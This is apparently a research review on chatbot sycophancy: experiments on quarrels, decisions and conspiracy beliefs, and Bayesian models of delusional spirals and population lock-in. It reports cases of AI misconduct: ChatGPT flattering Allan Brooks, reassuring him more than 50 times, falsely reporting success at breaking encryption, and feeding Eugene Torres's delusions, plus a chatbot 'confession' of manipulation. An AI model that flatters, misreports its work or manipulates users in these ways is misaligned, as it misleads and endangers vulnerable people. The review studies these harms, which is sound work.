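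Rathje and colleagues tested an ordinary chatbot, a clear strength of their study, and found no significant rise in how extreme people's views were. That result may not apply to quarrels. Companies have good reasons to train their chatbots to be balanced about gun control, but on personal matters the same chatbots often endorse what the user did. A chatbot given no special instructions can also do harm outside politics. In the number-rule task, it raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses.

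The unprompted chatbots in such experiments may also have less information about their users than the ones people use every day. Researchers at Penn State found that language models became more agreeable when they had a short profile of the user in memory, and mirrored the user's political views more when they could infer those views. A chatbot that has talked to someone about politics for months might therefore agree more than a new one in an experiment.

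The ratings of trust and quality have the same limitation as the main results. They show that people liked agreement better than disapproval, but not whether people want more agreement than ordinary chatbots already give.

### After the conversation

All the effects described here were measured immediately. Rathje and colleagues asked about attitudes before and after a short chat, and Cheng and colleagues asked about people's judgements and intentions after a single reply or eight rounds of conversation. The experiments therefore don't show how much of the effect would remain a week later.

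A small shift in someone's opinion on immigration makes little difference if it fades within days. But people often ask for advice about a quarrel while they are deciding what to write to the other person, and an angry message can do lasting damage even if the sender regrets it the next day. The researchers came closest to measuring such behaviour through the messages participants wrote, but did not follow up to see whether anyone repaired a real relationship.

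*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,075 people and 12,766 conversations. One followed users for longer, over three weeks, and used a sample chosen to match the US population. They found that agreeable chatbots gave people emotional support straight away and changed how they approached their closest relationships. The studies measured a different outcome from the earlier quarrel experiments, so they don't show that people stayed convinced they were right. But agreeable chatbots might indirectly affect which views people hear. If Ruth finds her flatmate tiring to talk to after three weeks with an agreeable chatbot, she may stop mentioning the router to the one person who would tell her she is wrong about it.

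## Thirty decisions made with and without chatbot advice

Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who talked to a chatbot before making a decision with people who faced the same decision without one, a comparison missing from the experiments on quarrels. In March 2026, they recruited 1,510 American adults, each of whom made ten decisions picked at random from a set of thirty. Other researchers had already put together almost the same set for a different project, so Conlon and Schwardmann couldn't pick tasks that were likely to produce a particular result.

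Seven of the tasks, such as working out a taxpayer's bill, had a correct answer. The rest, such as deciding how much to invest in shares or give to a stranger, depended at least partly on people's own tastes, values or guesses about others. In 24 of the thirty tasks, participants' decisions could affect their pay.

### From a first leaning to a final choice

In one task, three strangers each have $3 and secretly decide how much to put into a shared fund. The experimenters multiply the fund by 1.2 and split it equally. Each dollar put in gains the group 20 cents but returns only 40 cents to the person who gave it.

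After reading the rules, participants said whether they leaned towards contributing a significant amount or not much. The software then randomly assigned them to no chat, an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. Each chatbot ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Both had the same instructions, except that the more sycophantic one had an extra line asking it to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

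The conversation began with a prepared message that described the task and stated the participant's leaning. It lasted two and a half to four minutes. Participants then made their final choice and rated how certain they were that it was best for them.

Conlon and Schwardmann published two chatbot conversations about the shared fund, both with participants who leaned towards contributing little. One told the ordinary chatbot that they would normally give at least half. The chatbot suggested 40 to 50% as a compromise and worked out the 40-cent return, and the participant contributed $1.61. The other told the more sycophantic chatbot that people had been less than generous in the past. The chatbot called this experience "a valuable guide" and said that protecting one's own money was fine, and the participant contributed nothing. These two cases are only illustrations, since both participants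 might have made the same choices without a chatbot.

### The gap between opposite leanings

To measure how one-sided the chatbots were, the researchers listed 201 arguments that might come up in the thirty tasks and used a language model to record which ones each chatbot raised. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Research assistants checked 160 conversations and agreed with the language model's coding 79% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

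The researchers then compared the final choices of people who had started with opposite leanings. They measured the gap in standard deviations of the choices people made without a chatbot:

| Condition | Share of arguments supporting the leaning | Gap between opposite leanings | Change from no chat (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | – | 1.03 | – |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 | −0.22 (−0.28 to −0.15) |
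| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |

The ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap between the two sides, even though most of its arguments supported what people already wanted to do. Both sides moved towards the middle by similar amounts. The more sycophantic chatbot removed nearly all of this convergence, but it didn't push people further apart than they would have been without a chatbot.

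The estimates showed convergence in 25 of the thirty tasks. The clearest sign of divergence was in how much people would pay for coffee (p = 0.054), but one such result among thirty could easily be due to chance. Convergence did not differ significantly between tasks with a correct answer and matters of opinion, or between moral and other decisions.

The headline figure probably overstates the convergence, because three of the tasks offered only two options. Someone who leans towards cooperating and would have cooperated without advice can only switch to not cooperating, which narrows the gap. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in those three tasks with people's certainty about which option was best, the overall convergence fell from 0.22 to 0.14 standard deviations but remained statistically significant.

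In a survey of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would make choices diverge. Only 10% predicted convergence at least as large as the experiment found. The survey had asked about sycophancy just beforehand, which may have made the experts more pessimistic. Most of those who predicted convergence expected sycophancy to backfire by making people suspicious. If suspicion had caused the convergence, the more sycophantic chatbot should have produced more of it, but it produced less.

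### How slanted advice can bring people together

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect chatbots to lean their way and correct for it. In their model, the chatbot has its own estimate of the best answer, *s*, and shifts it towards the user's side by an amount β, the slant. A user who leans towards a high number therefore gets the message *s* + β, and one who leans towards a low number gets *s* − β. Each user removes the slant they expect, *b*, and averages what is left with their own first view:

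final choice = (1 − *w*) × first view + *w* × (message with the expected slant removed)

The weight *w* is larger when the user is less sure of their first view, the chatbot is better informed or its slant is more predictable. If *G* is the gap between the two users' first views, advice changes the gap by

*w* × [2(β − *b*) − *G*]

Suppose two people have $1,000 each. One is inclined to put $700 into a share fund and the other $300. The chatbot's own estimate of the best amount is $600, and both people give its advice a weight of 0.25.

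| Actual slant | Slant users expect | First person invests | Second person invests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | $700 | $300 | $400 |
| $100 | $100 | $675 | $375 | $300 |
| $100 | $0 | $700 | $350 | $350 |
| $300 | $100 | $725 | $325 | $400 |
| $400 | $100 | $750 | $300 | $450 |

When the slant is $100, the chatbot recommends $700 to the first person and $500 to the second. If both expect that slant, they correct for it, get $600, and move a quarter of the way there. If the slant is $300 and they still expect $100, the gap between them stays at $400. The more sycophantic chatbot had roughly this effect in the experiment. An even larger unexpected slant would widen the gap.

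The model also predicts that people who underestimate the slant will converge less. In the experiment, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly, but only 0.10 among those who used it less often. Conlon and Schwardmann think frequent users know better what to expect.

This is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure how much slant people expected. Frequent users also found the conversations more useful, so they may have converged more because they gave the advice more weight, without correcting any better for slant. In the example, even people who expect no slant end up $50 closer together. Convergence alone therefore doesn't show that anyone corrected for the slant, because mildly slanted advice can still contain enough useful information to bring people together.

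The idea that people expect a slant also seems to conflict with the earlier political experiments, where people rated chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased. People might correct for a slant out of habit without recognising it as bias, but that would need a separate test.

### Other possible reasons for the convergence

The evidence that people learned something from the conversations is stronger. In the tasks with correct answers, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Participants converged more when the chatbot stated more facts or gave a larger share of arguments against their leaning. The balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did, much as one-sided facts mattered more than validation in the political experiments.

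Conlon and Schwardmann also looked for signs of other explanations:

- **More time to think.** Longer conversations didn't produce more convergence. But every conversation lasted about three minutes, so this says little about the difference between three minutes of thought and none. A control group that spent the time thinking alone would be a better test.
- **Opposing arguments were newer to people.** If so, each one should have had more influence than a supporting argument, but the two had similar influence in opposite directions.
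- **Praise made criticism easier to accept.** Opposing arguments were no more strongly linked to convergence when more supporting ones came with them.
- **The ordinary chatbot seemed critical by comparison.** Participants used both chatbots, so the sycophantic one might have made the other look tougher. But there was already clear convergence in the first five tasks, and it didn't change significantly in the last five.

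Most of these tests compare conversations that differed in ways the researchers didn't assign at random, so they can't settle the question. A participant who asks for the other side will hear more opposing arguments, but may also have already been more willing to change their mind.

### What users want and what companies offer

Competition could make chatbots more sycophantic if people prefer flattery. After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot on a five-point scale and said whether they wanted the same one for a later task. The more sycophantic version scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. Participants were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though this difference was not significant at the 5% level.

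This is compatible with the experiments on quarrels, where people preferred agreement to disapproval, if people like about as much agreement as current chatbots already give. Participants in the thirty-task experiment also wanted a chatbot's help more often with problems that were complex or had a correct answer, and less often with moral decisions. We may not be able to infer much about the demand for advice on a quarrel from the demand for advice on a tax calculation.

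To see whether their ordinary chatbot was typical, the researchers sent the opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every model gave, on average, more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three-quarters were less one-sided than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and none was as one-sided as the more sycophantic version. Models released since 2024 showed no trend towards more sycophancy.

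This comparison covers only each model's first reply, so it can't show whether a model changes its position when a user objects. The researchers counted the roughly 27% of replies with no classifiable argument as evenly balanced, which makes the models look less one-sided than their arguments were.

### Weak commitments and rising certainty

Participants had learned about each decision only minutes before, so they had little reason to defend their first leaning, whereas Ruth has blamed her router for a month and may have told her friends. She also words her own questions, while participants sent the prepared opening message unchanged 86% of the time. That message stated a leaning but described the problem fairly, unlike a question about *why* Wi-Fi ruins sleep. Each conversation was also about a new problem, so the chatbot couldn't reinforce the same belief day after day.

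Convergence is also not always an improvement. When a question has a correct answer, people who start on opposite sides should usually move closer together as they learn more. But someone who hates losing money should probably invest a different amount from someone who doesn't mind. If advice brings their choices together, one of them may end up with a less suitable investment.

The chatbots also made people more certain. In tasks without a correct answer, certainty about the final choice rose by 0.13 standard deviations with the ordinary chatbot and by 0.20 with the more sycophantic one. On a separate measure, the more sycophantic chatbot made people surer that the best answer lay on the side they had first favoured. On this measure, the gap between people with opposite leanings was 0.12 standard deviations wider than without a chatbot, although their choices hadn't moved apart. Agreeing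 chatbots also raised certainty in the political experiments.

### Arguing with conspiracy beliefs

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether chatbots can also change beliefs that people already hold. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. The arguments reduced belief by about 20%, even among people with entrenched beliefs, and the effect was still present two months later.

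According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false. In September 2026, the researchers corrected their published data, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The main analyses now include 2,044 people instead of 2,190, but the effect is still about 20%.

The same researchers removed possible causes of the effect one at a time in two new experiments with 2,193 people (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026, *Just the Facts*). The effect persisted when they presented the conversation as a debate, roughly halved the length of the replies, or replaced the conversation with a single message tailored to the person. It fell substantially only when they told the chatbot to persuade people without facts or arguments.

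Some participants learned beforehand that the chatbot would try to change their minds. If people discount a slant they know about, as in Conlon and Schwardmann's model, this warning should have weakened the chatbot's effect, but it didn't weaken it substantially. But only 132 people were in that group, and the experiment was designed to detect a halving of the effect, so it could have missed a smaller reduction. People may also discount specific facts less than general advice, because they can check facts.

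### Ignoring a correction and accepting one too easily

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 students each use two chatbots to fix faulty machine-learning programs, one that validated their mistaken ideas and one that corrected them. On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the validating one. Corrections didn't always work, even though the corrective chatbot had help that ordinary ones lack from a separate model, which the researchers gave the solutions so that it could identify each student's misconceptions.

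One student was convinced that a program was not overfitting (learning the quirks of its training data instead of general patterns). When the corrective chatbot said directly that it was, the student ignored the suggested fix and later rated the chatbot as less reliable because it had insisted on the point. Bo and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. This is a single case, though, and the corrective chatbot improved students' mistaken beliefs overall.

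In interviews, 17 of the 24 students didn't describe any difference in how readily the two chatbots agreed with them. The validating chatbot did less harm to the beliefs of students who used AI more, although they were no better at noticing the sycophancy. This is consistent with people unconsciously correcting for a slant, but 24 students are too few to be sure.

People can also accept a correction too readily. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people read short descriptions of patients and chose one of three diagnoses for each. A recorded AI voice then agreed or disagreed, and participants could change their diagnosis. They changed it in 45.7% of cases when the voice disagreed and in 1.2% when it agreed. Whether the voice sounded human or mechanical made no detectable difference.

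Agreement from the AI raised participants' confidence by 0.96 points on a seven-point scale, while disagreement lowered it by only 0.09. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues see this asymmetry as evidence of confirmation bias. They argue that if people were simply deferring to the AI, their confidence would change about equally in both directions.

But deference can produce an asymmetry too. Suppose someone is 60% sure of a diagnosis, considers the other two equally likely, and believes the AI is right 90% of the time. If it agrees, they should become 96% sure. If it disagrees, they should switch and be 82% sure of the new diagnosis, so their confidence rises either way. In the experiment, people who switched were on average 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one, while people who kept their choice lost 0.36 points. A mixture of trusting and sceptical participants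 could therefore largely explain why the average change after disagreement was small.

The researchers set the voice to disagree in half of the cases, whether or not the participant was right, so some of the people who switched may have given up a correct diagnosis.

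## Long conversations that end in false certainty

The people in these experiments spent minutes with a chatbot, while Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter living near Toronto, spent 300 hours with ChatGPT over 21 days in May 2025. He came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. The development of his delusion is unusually well documented because he gave reporters the entire conversation.

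### Two conversations with ChatGPT

Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of *The New York Times* analysed the transcript of Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, and their report also ran in DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. The conversation began after Brooks's eight-year-old son showed him a video about pi, and Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number in simple terms. When they moved on to physics, Brooks remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". It later described his vague idea about mathematics and time as "revolutionary".

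Brooks, who hadn't finished high school, was sceptical. Eight hours after his first question, he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT answered that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. When he wanted proof, ChatGPT wrote programs to break standard encryption, made little headway and reported success anyway. It urged him to warn government agencies, and he did. Almost nobody replied, and ChatGPT said the silence was a sign of how serious his findings were.

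The episode ended when Brooks described the work to Google's chatbot Gemini, which put the chance that the discovery was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He confronted ChatGPT again, and after a long exchange it said the discovery wasn't real. But when the reporters gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude excerpts from the middle of the ChatGPT conversation and asked for the next reply, both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had. The reporters concluded that Gemini had identified the delusion because Brooks presented the whole scenario in his first message instead of building it up piece by piece.

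Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), reprinted from the *Times*, reports that in May 2025 he asked it about simulation theory, the idea that we live in a digital copy of the world. Longreads quotes one reply: "This world wasn't built for you". Torres came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) recounts that he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice.

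When Torres later confronted ChatGPT, it replied, "I lied. I manipulated. I wrapped control in poetry", and claimed to have done the same to 12 other people, according to eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink*. This confession also agreed with him, since it confirmed what he now suspected and gave him another dramatic story to believe. Chandra and colleagues note that both men kept spiraling after they began to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic.

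Neither man had a history of mental illness, but that doesn't prove ChatGPT caused their beliefs. Gruber (2025), a technology writer, argues that the report on Torres shows ChatGPT feeding his delusions but offers no evidence that it caused them. Clinicians also disagree about Brooks. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of his chat saw signs of a manic episode and thought his cannabis use was significant, while his own therapist didn't consider him psychotic. The transcripts are strong evidence of what the men were exposed to, because they record exactly what the chatbot wrote, but they can't show what either man would have believed that spring without it.

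### Case counts and lawsuits

The Human Line Project, a non-profit support group, collects cases like these. Chandra and colleagues report that it had almost 300 in late 2025, and Futurism's *Crunching Numbers* reports 350 by March 2026. The highest published figure is 414, from a BBC investigation summarised by Audience Intelligence. A *Guardian* article of March 2026, quoted by Irish Tech News, reports that the group's cases come from 22 countries and include 15 suicides and 90 hospitalisations.

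There is no single count of lawsuits. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) report in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* that two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025, with allegations that included delusions and suicide. Chandra and colleagues count five wrongful-death suits against AI companies, which may overlap with those seven. Milton (2026) reports in *Man vs. Machine* that Brooks is also suing OpenAI. Court Watch describes a suit against Google over the death of a man who used Gemini. Google says Gemini referred him to a crisis line several times.

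None of these numbers gives a rate. People submit their own cases or those of relatives, so the total depends on who has heard of the group, and publicity could explain much of the total's growth. People who still believe their delusions have no reason to report them. Some people on the list might have become delusional without a chatbot. It would also mean very little to divide the total by ChatGPT's weekly users, about 700 million in August 2025, and get one case per 1.7 million users, because the cases built up over a longer period, involve more than one chatbot and include only those that were reported.

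BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?* reports that a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude found severe "disempowerment", a category that includes distorted beliefs about reality, in fewer than one in a thousand. This is a rate per conversation, so it doesn't show how many people were affected. A thousand such conversations could come from a thousand people or from ten people who had a hundred each.

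### A spiral one round at a time

Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out whether sycophancy could produce a spiral in someone who reasons perfectly. The conversation is about a question with two possible answers, *H* = 1 and *H* = 0, and the true answer is 1. For Ruth, let *H* = 1 mean that the router is harmless and *H* = 0 that it ruins her sleep. She starts out thinking that both are equally likely. Each round has four steps:

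1. Ruth states an opinion, *H**. She chooses it at random in proportion to her current belief, so if she is 60% sure that the router is to blame, she blames it in 60% of rounds.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, *D*₁ and *D*₂. Each is either reassuring (*D* = 1) or alarming (*D* = 0). Because the router is harmless, each fact is reassuring with probability 3/5. If the router were harmful, the probability would be 2/5.
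3. The chatbot sends a report, ρ, which gives the value of one of the facts. With probability π, the chatbot is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports *H**, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. Ruth updates her belief by Bayes' rule:

new odds of *H* = 0 = old odds × P(ρ | *H* = 0) / P(ρ | *H* = 1)

In the simplest version, Ruth doesn't know about sycophancy and treats each report as a true fact picked at random. An alarming fact has a probability of 3/5 if the router is harmful and 2/5 if it is harmless. Each alarming report therefore multiplies the odds that the router is to blame by 1.5, and each reassuring report divides them by 1.5. Only the difference between the two counts matters:

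| Alarming reports minus reassuring ones | Odds that the router is to blame | Ruth's confidence that it is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 6 | 11.4 to 1 | 91.9% |
| 11 | 86.5 to 1 | 98.9% |
| 12 | 129.7 to 1 | 99.2% |

Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic delusional spiral as a conversation in which the user becomes at least 99% confident in the false answer at any point within 100 rounds. That confidence equals odds of 99 to 1, which Ruth passes after 12 net alarming reports. The chatbot only supports what she has just said and has no goal of convincing her of anything, but each supporting report makes her more likely to say the same thing in the next round.

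### Four simulations

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each of eleven values of π, from 0 to 1. They tested chatbots that could invent facts and chatbots that could only choose between true ones. They also tested users who were unaware of sycophancy and users who knew how the chatbot worked but not how sycophantic it was.

| | Unaware user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot can invent facts | Spirals increase with π and reach 50% when π is 1 | Far fewer spirals; more than with an impartial chatbot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5, with a decline from 0.6 |
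| Chatbot reports only true facts | Fewer spirals than with invented facts, but they still increase with π | Fewer than for unaware users; more than with an impartial chatbot when π is 0.2 or higher |

Spirals are rare with an impartial chatbot (π = 0). The rules imply that even in an unlimited conversation, a run of misleading facts would bring an unaware user to 99% confidence in the false answer only about 0.8% of the time. When π is 1 and the chatbot can invent facts, its reports depend entirely on what the user says, like the examples drawn from a user's own guess in the earlier analysis. Half of all users then end up certain of the wrong answer.

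The researchers also tested a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused some spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did with unaware users. Invented facts are therefore only part of the problem in the model.

A chatbot that is always sycophantic but never lies can also mislead by choosing which facts to report. When Ruth blames the router, the chatbot gives her an alarming report if at least one of its two facts is alarming, which happens 64% of the time. When she says the router is harmless, it gives her an alarming report only if both facts are alarming, which happens 16% of the time. If she considers the two answers equally likely, these rates average 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot. But once she is more than 71% sure that the router is to blame, most of the reports she gets are alarming, even though most of the facts are reassuring.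 Three more alarming reports than reassuring ones are enough to take her past that point. In an unlimited conversation, about 15% of unaware users would eventually reach 99% confidence in the false answer.

Awareness helps because an informed user gives agreement less weight. Suppose Ruth knows that a chatbot can invent facts and is sycophantic half the time. If she blames the router and gets an alarming report, her odds that the router is to blame rise by a factor of only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. She would need 35 such reports in a row to pass 99%, instead of the 12 she would need if she were unaware of the sycophancy. A report that contradicts her keeps its full weight, because a sycophantic reply would never contradict her.

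Agreement is still some evidence, because some of it is honest, and an unlucky series of reports can mislead Ruth. But if her assumptions about the chatbot are right, she can reach 99% confidence in a false answer in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Otherwise, the answers she held with 99% confidence would be wrong too often. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the increases for informed users are sometimes small, but argue that small rates matter because so many people use chatbots.

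Very high sycophancy is easier to detect because the chatbot almost never disagrees. An impartial chatbot would agree with Ruth ten times in a row less than 1% of the time, so after ten agreements she has good reason to distrust it. A truthful sycophant is harder to recognise because it has to disagree with her whenever both facts it has contradict her. For informed users, the truthful chatbot was therefore more misleading than the one that could invent facts. Stopping chatbots from making things up could make their remaining bias harder to notice.

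### What an ideal reasoner can't tell us about people

"Ideal" describes how the simulated users draw conclusions. The unaware user reasons perfectly from the false assumption that the chatbot picks its facts at random. The model shows that a spiral can occur without lazy or wishful thinking, which is a good reason not to treat people like Brooks as foolish, though they may not have reasoned as the simulated users do. Brooks was skipping meals and sleeping little, and the model doesn't include either factor.

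Chandra and colleagues describe their results as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That limit applies only to someone with no other source of information, and Brooks could ask Gemini. According to Michigan Public (2026), another user, James, was still convinced that he had to rescue his chatbot when he read about Brooks in the *Times* and recognised his own situation. A person who ignored chatbots altogether would also do better than the ideal reasoner on this measure, without being a better thinker.

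The simulated user also starts at even odds, which is far too high for the claim that a formula could take down the internet. If Brooks had started by giving it a one-in-a-million chance, he would have needed 46 net supporting reports to reach 99%. He would also almost never have stated the belief, so the chatbot would almost never have supported it. The model can explain how someone who half believes a claim becomes certain of it, but not how a question about pi led to that half-belief. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) extends this line of work with a user who enjoys flattery, and shows how opinion can switch between two stable states, one of them delusional.

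A more specific problem is that the simulated chatbot supports whatever the user has just said, so a user who expresses doubt gets a reason to doubt. But when Brooks expressed doubt, ChatGPT defended the theory more than 50 times. He may have been hoping for reassurance, and ChatGPT may have responded to that. It may also have been continuing the story they had already built.

### Transcripts from people who spiralled

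Moore, Anthis and colleagues at Stanford and other universities tested that possibility on chat logs from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages, and where the model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o. A language model labelled each message, and its labels matched the majority judgement of human readers 78% of the time in a test sample.

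The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average. Over 70% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, but that figure includes summaries of what the user had just said, which can be harmless. The researchers also had no comparison group of people who used chatbots heavily without harm, so it isn't clear which of these features are specific to spirals.

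Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used nearly the same logs to estimate who influenced whom. Their statistical model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion from all the earlier messages that did. The influence of each earlier message fades over time. They measured influence in log-odds, where an increase of 0.69 doubles the odds of a delusional message:

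| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until it halves | Average over the conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User's earlier messages on their later ones | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest influence on average, roughly tripling the odds of another delusional reply. This pattern fits Brooks's experience better than simple agreement with the latest message does. It also suggests that developers should test whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a false claim, not just whether it endorses one.

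The model fitted the data better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user, but this doesn't prove that the influence was causal. If a conversation stays on the same delusional subject for an hour, one delusional reply will predict the next without causing it. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured factors could explain the pattern, and that an experiment designed to induce delusions would be unethical. Their labels also describe what people wrote, which isn't always what they believed.

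Researchers can safely experiment on the chatbot's side of the conversation. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed 589 excerpts from 18 of these users to newer models. At each point, a model received the original conversation so far and wrote the next reply, which was not carried into later turns. The researchers had chosen excerpts that showed harmful behaviour, and delusional content appeared in 86.2% of the original replies they scored for it. The rate was 50.3% when they ran GPT-4o again, 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15.6% for GPT-5.4.

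Newer or larger models were not consistently better, and longer conversations made several problems worse. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, 30.0% of replies failed to discourage self-harm, rising to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. Tests that begin with a fresh chat may therefore miss the conditions in which people get into trouble. But replaying earlier messages forces a model to continue from replies it might never have written, so these rates don't show how often a new conversation would reach that point.

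### Could a whole population lock in a false belief?

Brooks and Torres ended up with very different beliefs. If chatbots only amplified what each person already suspected, users' errors would become more varied. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes a feedback loop that would have the opposite effect. Developers train language models on what people write, people adopt some of the models' views, and developers train the next models on what those people write. The paper argues that this could eventually lead a population to converge on the same false belief and hold it too firmly for new evidence to change.

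In their mathematical model, one AI system and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps making noisy measurements of it. The AI system combines everyone's current estimates and reports the result, which people then combine with their own measurements. The weight that the AI system gives to each person's estimate is λ₁, and the weight that each person gives to the AI system's is λ₂. The group is certain to settle on a false value if

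(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

and certain to find the true one otherwise.

The error comes from counting the same evidence repeatedly, because people treat the AI system's estimate as independent when it already contains their own earlier estimates. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, so each trip around the loop multiplies the apparent amount of old evidence by four. New measurements add only a fixed amount each time, so the group becomes ever more certain of a value that depends largely on early errors. With both weights below 0.1, the product would be less than 1 and the same 100 people would find the true value.

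Having millions of users does not necessarily make the condition easy to meet because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people may give each source less weight in a larger group. If an AI system gave each of a million users a millionth of the weight, adding more users would not bring lock-in closer. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI system learns independently of its users.

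They then simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, each playing a person with an opinion from a Reddit debate forum. Another copy played an authority that summarised everyone's opinions and reported back. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can work with arguments in ordinary language, but 100 copies of one model may be much more likely to converge than 100 people.

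Qiu and colleagues also searched WildChat for early signs of lock-in. WildChat contains about a year of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website. The researchers measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety on these subjects fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. The trend turned downward when the site switched to new versions of the models. When the researchers tracked the heaviest users individually, all six of their measures suggested less variety after such switches, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

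Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because something else may have changed around the same dates. Their measure also tracks the ideas people mention to a chatbot rather than what they believe. If a new version were better at editing sermons, for example, more people might bring it their sermons, and the messages would become less varied without anyone changing their mind about religion.

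## Stress and the preference for agreement

Brooks was sleeping little and skipping meals while ChatGPT reassured him, and Ruth has slept badly for a month. Strain like this may make agreement harder to resist. That idea combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that stress makes people favour evidence for what they already believe, that contradiction is unpleasant and agreement is a relief, and that stressed people therefore turn to agreeable feeds and chatbots and come away needing more agreement.

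### Weighing evidence under stress

*Social learning under acute stress* (Cingl, 2018), a carefully controlled experiment, found no effect of stress. The 140 participants were mostly students, and half went through a standard stress procedure. Each person in this half had a mock job interview on camera with two expressionless experimenters in white coats, then counted down from 4,578 in steps of 17. The other half read a text aloud and counted in easy steps. Saliva samples confirmed that the stressed group had higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol.

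Before and after this, participants played a guessing game. A computer picked one of two bags of marbles, and participants estimated the probability that it had picked each bag, updating their estimates as they saw marbles drawn from the chosen bag and then other players' guesses. Cingl had expected stressed people to rely more on the other players. They didn't, and they didn't weigh the marbles differently either. The results imply that stress changed the average answer after a marble by less than about 2 points out of 100. But participants had no reason to prefer either bag, so the experiment tested how stress affects reasoning in general. The effect might be different for beliefs people care about.

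A threat made people more open to unwelcome information about their own risks. In *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018) told 19 people they would give a filmed speech to judges at the end of the session. Another 16 expected only to write a short essay that nobody would judge. Everyone estimated their own risk of each of 40 misfortunes, such as burglary and card fraud, saw the average risk for people like them, and estimated again.

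People in the essay group adjusted their estimates more reliably when the news was good (a lower risk than they had thought) than when it was bad. People expecting the speech showed no such bias, because they took in more of the bad news. Those whose anxiety and skin conductance, a measure of bodily arousal, had risen most took in the most bad news. Among 28 firefighters in Colorado, those who felt more anxious on duty also responded more to bad news, although this result is only a correlation.

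Good and bad news both contradicted people's first estimates, so this experiment doesn't compare agreement with disagreement. But it is evidence against the idea that stress makes people resist every kind of contradiction.

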